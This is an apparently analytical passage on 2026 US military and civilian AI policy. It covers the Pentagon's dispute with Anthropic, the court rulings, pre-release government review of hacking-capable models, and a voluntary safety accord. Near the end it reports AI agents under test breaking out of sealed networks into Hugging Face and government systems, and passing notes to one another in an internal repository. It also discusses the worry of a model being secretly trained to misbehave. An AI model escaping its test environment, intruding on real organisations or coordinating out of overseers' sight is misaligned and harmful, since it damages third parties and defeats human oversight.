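Under the heading "Speed Wins" in his memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. If Hegseth meant this, he was telling staff to accept AI systems that might not behave as intended. But he did not define the word, and he may have meant agreement between different parts of the Pentagon, since he used "aligned" in a similar sense elsewhere in the memo. In that case he was telling staff not to wait for every office to agree, which could still mean overruling those responsible for safety.

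Hegseth's other instructions more clearly suggest that he prioritised speed. He wanted the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and said this would be a "primary procurement criterion". By comparison, Biden's memorandum had given the Department of Energy up to 30 days for its initial nuclear and radiological tests of a single model. The Pentagon could still test thoroughly if developers provided models before release, but Hegseth did not make early access a condition of purchase.

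He also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and created a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. The projects would be judged on speed, use and effect on missions, but the memo set no comparable measure for accidents or unsafe behaviour. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has also sharply reduced its central work testing major weapons and assessing risks to civilians.

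Congress could protect testing by writing it into law, since the board cannot waive a statute. The Institute for National Strategic Studies notes that House and Senate committee versions of the 2026 defence bill would require the Pentagon to develop AI governance frameworks and create teams to oversee and assess models.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also favoured rapid adoption of commercial frontier models. But Hegseth's version left out ethical principles and changed the meaning of "responsible AI". Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" and asked for tests of whether models answer objectively. In this passage, the only part about military use called for fewer restrictions.

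The memo is directly relevant to how whoever leads in AI might behave, because Hegseth believed that the American military was ahead. He wrote that it must "build on its lead over our adversaries" in adopting AI, but still described the situation as a race that required more speed. But he was discussing a lead in military use, not in the ability to build frontier models. He might also have been more cautious if tests had shown that a model the Pentagon was using could escape control.

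### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's own policy forbids it.

Suppose a developer's usage policy bans using its model to combine commercially available data about citizens into personal profiles, but government lawyers conclude that such profiling is legal. Under an ordinary contract that includes the policy, the military would have to use another product or negotiate an exception. An "any lawful use" clause would let it go ahead. The developer could sue if it disagreed with the lawyers, but it might never learn of the profiling if the work was classified.

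The clause does not by itself change how the model behaves. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, it would still refuse them when the contract permitted the use. Meeting the request for "minimal refusal rates" would have weakened this second barrier too.

There is a good democratic argument for the clause, because voters can remove a government that misuses its armed forces but not the head of an AI company. Aircraft manufacturers also do not choose which missions their planes fly. However, the law was mostly written for human decisions and may permit uses for which a model is not yet reliable enough. A developer that forbids its model from controlling weapons may be warning about the model's reliability as well as expressing a moral opinion. Defense One notes that Hegseth did not explicitly withdraw the Pentagon's preference for human control over autonomous force,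 so commanders might interpret their obligations differently.

The Pentagon later used similar terms. It signed agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

### What the customer rewards

Military customers give developers some good incentives, because armies need models that follow orders, behave predictably and don't leak secrets. Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and makes research on these qualities a priority. It also offers companies help with vetting staff and protecting data centres. Better protection against theft would be especially valuable, since companies scored worst on model weight security among their White House commitments.

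A model that follows every instruction can still help an authorised user cause serious harm. The Pentagon's demands for control would not prevent this, and its demands for fewer refusals would make it more likely. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* of tension between the new contract terms and commercial safeguards, and suggests that companies may need separate products for military customers. Tests of the public version would then reveal less about the military one, and outsiders would probably not see the results of any tests on the military version.

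The 30-day target runs from a model's public release, so a developer can take longer over safety tests without missing the deadline. But if a rival releases a more capable model in the meantime, the Pentagon will want the rival's model.

Seng (2026) argues in *Palantir, OpenAI und Google* that mutual dependence between the state and a few companies is shifting power to the companies. The argument is most convincing for knowledge and equipment, because the Pentagon relies on developers both for the models and for warnings about them. The companies have less financial reason to defer to the Pentagon, since OpenAI's two-year contract was worth at most $100 million a year, which is modest for a leading AI company. However, defence work also gives them influence and access to officials who can help or harm the rest of their business.

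The Pentagon has tried to reduce its dependence on any single developer. It hired four in 2025, and Hegseth wanted systems with interchangeable parts, so that the military could replace one company's model with another's. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company could disable a system the military relied on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The order protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation, but it could also delay a repair if the developer discovered a dangerous fault and officials were reluctant to interrupt the system.

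Having several suppliers protects the government from a single company's demands, but it makes safety restrictions harder to maintain. If four companies offer similar models and one insists on limits, the Pentagon can turn to the other three, as it did when Anthropic refused to drop its limits in early 2026.

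## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed, responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that bars a supplier from defence contracts on security grounds. According to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026), the government had historically reserved this label for foreign companies.

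### From negotiation to ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic allowed military users to do more than ordinary customers, including offensive hacking, but its terms for military users had always contained the two limits.

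In autumn 2025 the Pentagon planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI service for staff, and asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them. Over the winter its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, on the remaining two.

A military operation worsened the dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

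Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

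Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

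Several agencies obeyed within hours. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the consequences of working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they lasted.

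### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His language was extreme, but the underlying problem is real, because someone has to interpret any limit on use. If an agency collects thousands of Americans' messages while monitoring foreign suspects, it may be unclear whether this counts as mass surveillance. Under Anthropic's terms, a private company would have had a say in deciding that.

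Michael added that in December Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. The crew of a warship under very fast attack could not wait for such a call. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) made a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier they depend on "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

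Anthropic based its case partly on its knowledge of its own model. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not address. Work that once needed thousands of analysts might soon need very few, so a practice tolerable on a small scale could become oppressive without anyone breaking the law. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

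The Pentagon was right that a supplier should not approve individual military operations, and that rules for its forces have to work in an emergency. But the two sides could have agreed on emergency exceptions in advance. The Pentagon could also have bought a different model, and Anthropic never disputed that. A company that declines to sell on certain terms has much less power than one that can veto operations, so the Pentagon's argument about military policy justified ending the contract but not calling Anthropic a security threat.

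### The grounds for the designation

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. He warned that AI models are opaque and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government's main technical claim was wrong. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and it cannot see what military staff ask Claude to do. The government later stopped relying on this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by secretly training it to misbehave.

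That worry is more reasonable. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but researchers poorly understand how these models work internally, so a well-hidden flaw might go undetected. The same is true of every other developer's models, however, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

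Officials did not behave as if they expected sabotage. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude only days before he called the company a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation was signed, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." By April the White House was discussing ways to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

### Two laws and two courts

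Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March. Congress passed the older law, section 3252, because it feared attacks on military systems through a global technology industry. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier if "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function.

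Judge Lin heard the challenge to the section 3252 designation in San Francisco. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily suspended the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

Only the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review designations under the 2018 law, and on 8 April it refused to suspend this one. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

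In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had insisted on the same limits for two years while officials praised its work. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the disagreement became public, and Michael's memo listed the company's public statements among the reasons to distrust it. Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract.

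The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin did reject the company's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions did not matter. Anthropic's training influences how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Katsas was also concerned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals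 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law must refer to deliberate subversion and deception, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

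| | Section 3252 | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit only |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Lawful because of urgency, and any error did no harm |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

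The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. The D.C. Circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted, partly because Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors, which are hard to explain as a response to one contract term.

Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, because Michael gave the company's public statements as a reason in his own memo. Henderson's warning is also persuasive. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading a defense secretary could designate almost any of them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about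 what counts as a risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that day that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Unless the court intervenes, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force.

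### The companies that replaced Anthropic

Claude had been the only AI model allowed on the Pentagon's classified network, according to the Washington Examiner, and Pentagon staff had used it with Palantir's Maven system to choose targets in the war with Iran. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with eight other companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection.

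The agreed term, "lawful operational use", does not necessarily rule out safeguards. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI had announced its own deal with the department, which reportedly included an agreed "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether he was right, because the Pentagon blacked out the oversight section of the OpenAI contract amendment it released. If OpenAI did keep technical safeguards, the Pentagon may object less to a model that refuses some requests than to a contract that forbids some uses.

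Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models by 10 September and expected to finish that month. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, but the dispute had ended plans to add Claude (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

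It is hard to tell how much capability the Pentagon lost. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in saying so. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed this mainly on the limits of GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents, so the difference is not a fair measure of the models. Replacing the main model on classified systems during a war must still have taken considerable effort.

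### The June memorandum

On 6 June, during the litigation, Trump signed the national security memorandum that replaced Biden's rules for military and intelligence AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as a partial turn towards caution and names the dispute with Anthropic as one influence.

The memorandum requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" across the national security agencies, a rule the government made for itself. Trump justified it by the need to protect American troops, but he also told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The requirement's effect will depend on which tests officials consider necessary, especially given Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models.

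The ban on unlawful surveillance of Americans does little to address Amodei's concern, which was about surveillance that is legal because the law was not written with AI in mind.

Agencies also gained the power to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. If the government had only ended its contracts with Anthropic, it would have settled who decides military policy without labeling an American company an adversary. The power could still discourage suppliers from objecting, because one that raises an awkward concern more than once might lose its contract.

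### Restrictions on use and tests of safety

The government punished Anthropic for restricting how the military could use Claude, which is different from opposing safety tests. The Pentagon tested each new version of Claude before deploying it, and the court record contains no demand that Anthropic test less. A government could insist on complete freedom to use its AI and still delay a system that failed a test for loss of control. The dispute is therefore good evidence that this administration would not let a developer limit its use of AI, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a dangerous test result.

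The two issues overlap on autonomous weapons, because Amodei's objection was partly a warning about reliability, based on Anthropic's own testing. Hegseth called the concern understandable but still demanded that the company drop the limit. He may not have intended to use Claude in such weapons, since he told senators in April that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. Even so, he showed little interest in keeping a safeguard that Anthropic, which knew the model best, had recommended.

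The punishment may also make such warnings rarer. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions could discourage open debate among the people best placed to understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". A developer that finds a serious fault in a model the military relies on now has a reason to report it late or in milder terms. Whoever holds the lead in AI would depend heavily on early reports of such faults.

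The Pentagon gave up Claude, a model its leaders admired, to have more freedom in how it used AI. The move was expensive, but it was not an act of restraint. If one company's model were far ahead of the rest, a government that depended on it could not switch so easily and might be more tempted to compel the developer to cooperate, as Hegseth had threatened to do.

The courts might restrain a government in that position, but their record so far is mixed. Lin suspended Trump's ban within a month, and the administration did not ask for an emergency stay of her order. The D.C. Circuit judges were much more reluctant to interfere with the supply of military AI during a war. Judges might be just as reluctant if the government told them it was in a close race with China for the most powerful AI.

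## The United States, April to August 2026: early government access to new models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The White House was deciding what to do about the model while the Pentagon was moving its work off Claude. In 2025 the Trump administration had written that developers should decide when to release their models. By the end of June 2026 it had issued an order on early government access, forced two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models.

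### What Mythos could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account.

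Anthropic could describe these flaws because the software's maintainers had already fixed them. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of the full description. Nobody can learn about the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can use the hash to check that the company has not altered the text.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

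Their head start was short. By the end of April, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had completed in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes later tests in which GPT-5.5 succeeded three times and a newer version of Mythos Preview six times. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated attack.

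The institute also estimates the longest hacking task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. If this length doubles every *d* months, then over *m* months it grows by a factor of

2<sup>*m*/*d*</sup>.

In November 2025 the institute estimated the doubling time, *d*, at eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether a faster trend had begun, partly because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

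Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). That result makes Mythos less unusual but no less dangerous. It also strengthens the case for government involvement, because one company's restraint achieves little if a rival has a similar model within weeks.

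### The order Trump did not sign

The government began by extending an existing programme. CAISI already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 5 May it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The White House also sent companies a draft executive order on 19 May. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the draft called for developers to submit certain frontier models to the government at least 90 days before release and to give operators of critical infrastructure early access. Participation would have been voluntary.

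Donald Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but he postponed it hours beforehand. He said he worried that it could weaken America's lead in technology, according to Fortune (2026), but did not identify the provisions he objected to. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had told him that the order could be too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. Sacks raised this at the last moment, although officials had briefed him in the preceding days, according to Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) in *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*.

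Press reports also named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk as opponents of the order, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. PYMNTS reported that Musk denied lobbying against the order and said he had spoken to Trump only after the decision. A source told Axios that the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

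Trump believed that the United States was ahead in AI, and he treated that lead as something to protect rather than as time for testing, even though companies could have declined the review.

Trump changed his mind within two weeks. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, led the work on the order, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026). *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* recounts a meeting on 1 June that Sacks joined remotely. Trump approved the order that night because he felt enough companies had accepted a 30-day review.

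Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed order nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The main change was a shorter review, which Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes was cut from 90 days to 30. The 90 days in the draft was a minimum, whereas the 30 days in the signed order is a maximum, so a developer could give the government three days and still comply.

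Companies had reason to want a short review, since their rivals keep improving. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete grows by about 16% in one month and 56% in three. But 90 days would have given testers a better chance to find a problem, wait for the developer's fix and retest the model.

### What section 3 says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of the order concerns defending government computers and helping hospitals, banks and utilities find and fix software flaws. Section 3, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, contains the provisions on new models. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security until 1 August to complete two tasks.

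One was a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The NSA has the expertise for this, but it also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to use these models as well as defend against them.

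The other task was to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public release could come later. For example, a developer could give the government a model on 1 September, let banks and power companies use it from 1 October, and release it to the public in November.

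The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days proved too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

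### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two models that Anthropic had just released, but by other means. The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut the models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

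Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. It said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as The Star's *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports. Because the government did not publish the directive, its legal basis was hard to assess, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department lifted the controls in late June, after Anthropic added safeguards against hacking.

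By then two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had made many changes during the talks, but Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) notes that he did not describe them.

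| Model | Government action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls on 12 June | Unavailable to all customers until late June |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Request for a limited release | Trusted partners from 26 June, the public from 9 July |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Access before release | Google disclosed this on 21 July |
| OpenAI's Astra | Voluntary review before release | OpenAI confirmed the review in early September |

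The Commerce Department manages the reviews, which have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking ability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards even during development (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

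In June the administration came closer than it had before to setting back its own goals. It held back leading American products while insisting that the country was in a race with China, and RANE warned that such restrictions could help Chinese rivals. But the delays lasted only weeks and mostly hurt the companies.

The government also did not restrict its own use of the technology. In a national security memorandum signed the same week as the order, Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The directive to Anthropic applied to foreigners, so the government could have been worried about the models' dangers or could have only wanted to keep a powerful hacking tool from other countries.

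### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework had been ready by the deadline, but it refused to reveal the contents. An official told Axios that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials discussed the framework with companies. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know.

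According to leaked details reported by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several parts of the administration review them. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who uses it and limits on access for the developer's staff.

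The limits on staff are a useful idea, because most earlier rules ignored companies' internal use of unreleased models. But a review that starts when a model is nearly ready for launch would miss what happens during development. Nolan, for example, describes how OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in back to early May, when agents under test began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository.

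The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. Reviews of closed models should give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, but only while open models are less capable than closed ones.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since companies could train their models to do well on published tests and attackers could learn which abilities worry it most. But these reasons don't justify hiding who reviews a model or what happens if it does badly. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

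### How it differs from Biden's order

| | Biden's order of 2023 | Trump's order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Published threshold of training compute | Classified threshold of measured hacking ability |
| Scope | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyber abilities |
| Force | Duty to report | Request for access |
| Timing | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
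| What the government receives | Information | The model itself |

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a model's measured ability is a stronger basis for review than the one in Biden's 2023 order. But officials can measure ability only once a model exists, so they lose the early notice that the order's threshold offered.

The result also depends on how much text the testers let a model process on each task. The AISI normally limits this so that it can compare models over time. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When the testers removed the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. A model could therefore fall below the NSA's threshold because the testers set a low limit.

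Trump's order is much narrower. A hacking benchmark shows whether a model can break into a computer when someone tells it to, but not whether it would do so without permission. The second question was just as urgent after the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer. CAISI could still test for other dangers under its agreements with developers, but a model that was poor at hacking and very good at designing biological viruses would not meet the order's definition.

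Biden's order had stronger terms than Trump's because it required companies to answer the government's questions, but it gave officials no power to delay a release. Trump's order disclaimed any licensing power, yet within a month of its signing his administration had forced two models off the market and delayed the general release of a third.

### Can a voluntary review stop a release?

Some critics think the voluntary system is already compulsory. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created it, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. When Altman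 confirmed the review of Astra, he told Axios' *AI+ Government* that it was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

A writer for Just Security takes the opposing view on legal grounds, arguing that the government cannot require permits for new models without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. The order does not claim that authority, so a developer that refused a review would not be violating the order.

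Both sides are partly right, because the order cannot stop a release but the government has other powers that can, at least for a while. Even a fast court ruling might come too late to help a company much. Anthropic waited 17 days for an injunction in its dispute with the Pentagon, longer than GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model or for a defence contract has good reason to agree to a short delay. A developer with little government business would face less pressure, and a company could avoid the framework altogether by publishing its model's weights.

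Informal pressure can also harm safety. In *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, a cyber law expert told Bloomberg Government that developers might stop cooperating if they thought the government's tests were inaccurate and it took drastic action anyway. Written rules with a right of appeal would reduce that risk.

Developers may come to prefer such rules. In June Altman planned to urge Congress not to require government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). By September OpenAI wanted "mandatory, capability-based" national safety regulation, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The two positions are compatible, since Congress could require tests and reports without letting officials block a model.

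The government would need a stronger testing body to run either system well. CAISI's new director lost the job within days in April, and the next director resigned after a few months, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By November the centre had a new name that included "Super Intelligence", but it had no permanent leader and only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had also stopped publishing its reports on model safety, so outsiders could not judge whether its reviews were thorough or whether officials had acted on the findings.

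## The United States, September to December 2026: a voluntary safety accord

Under the June order, the US government could measure how well a new model hacked when told to. From July, developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests without being told to. Donald Trump's administration responded with a one-page accord that left the companies to police themselves.

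### Break-ins during tests

A hacking test is safe only if the model can't reach anything outside the sealed network that holds its target. In 2026, models from four leading companies reached outside systems.

The best-known case was the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. By early August OpenAI had described how its agents coordinated during the incident, and reports of other break-ins were emerging, according to Nolan. In September Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack the Education Department's website.

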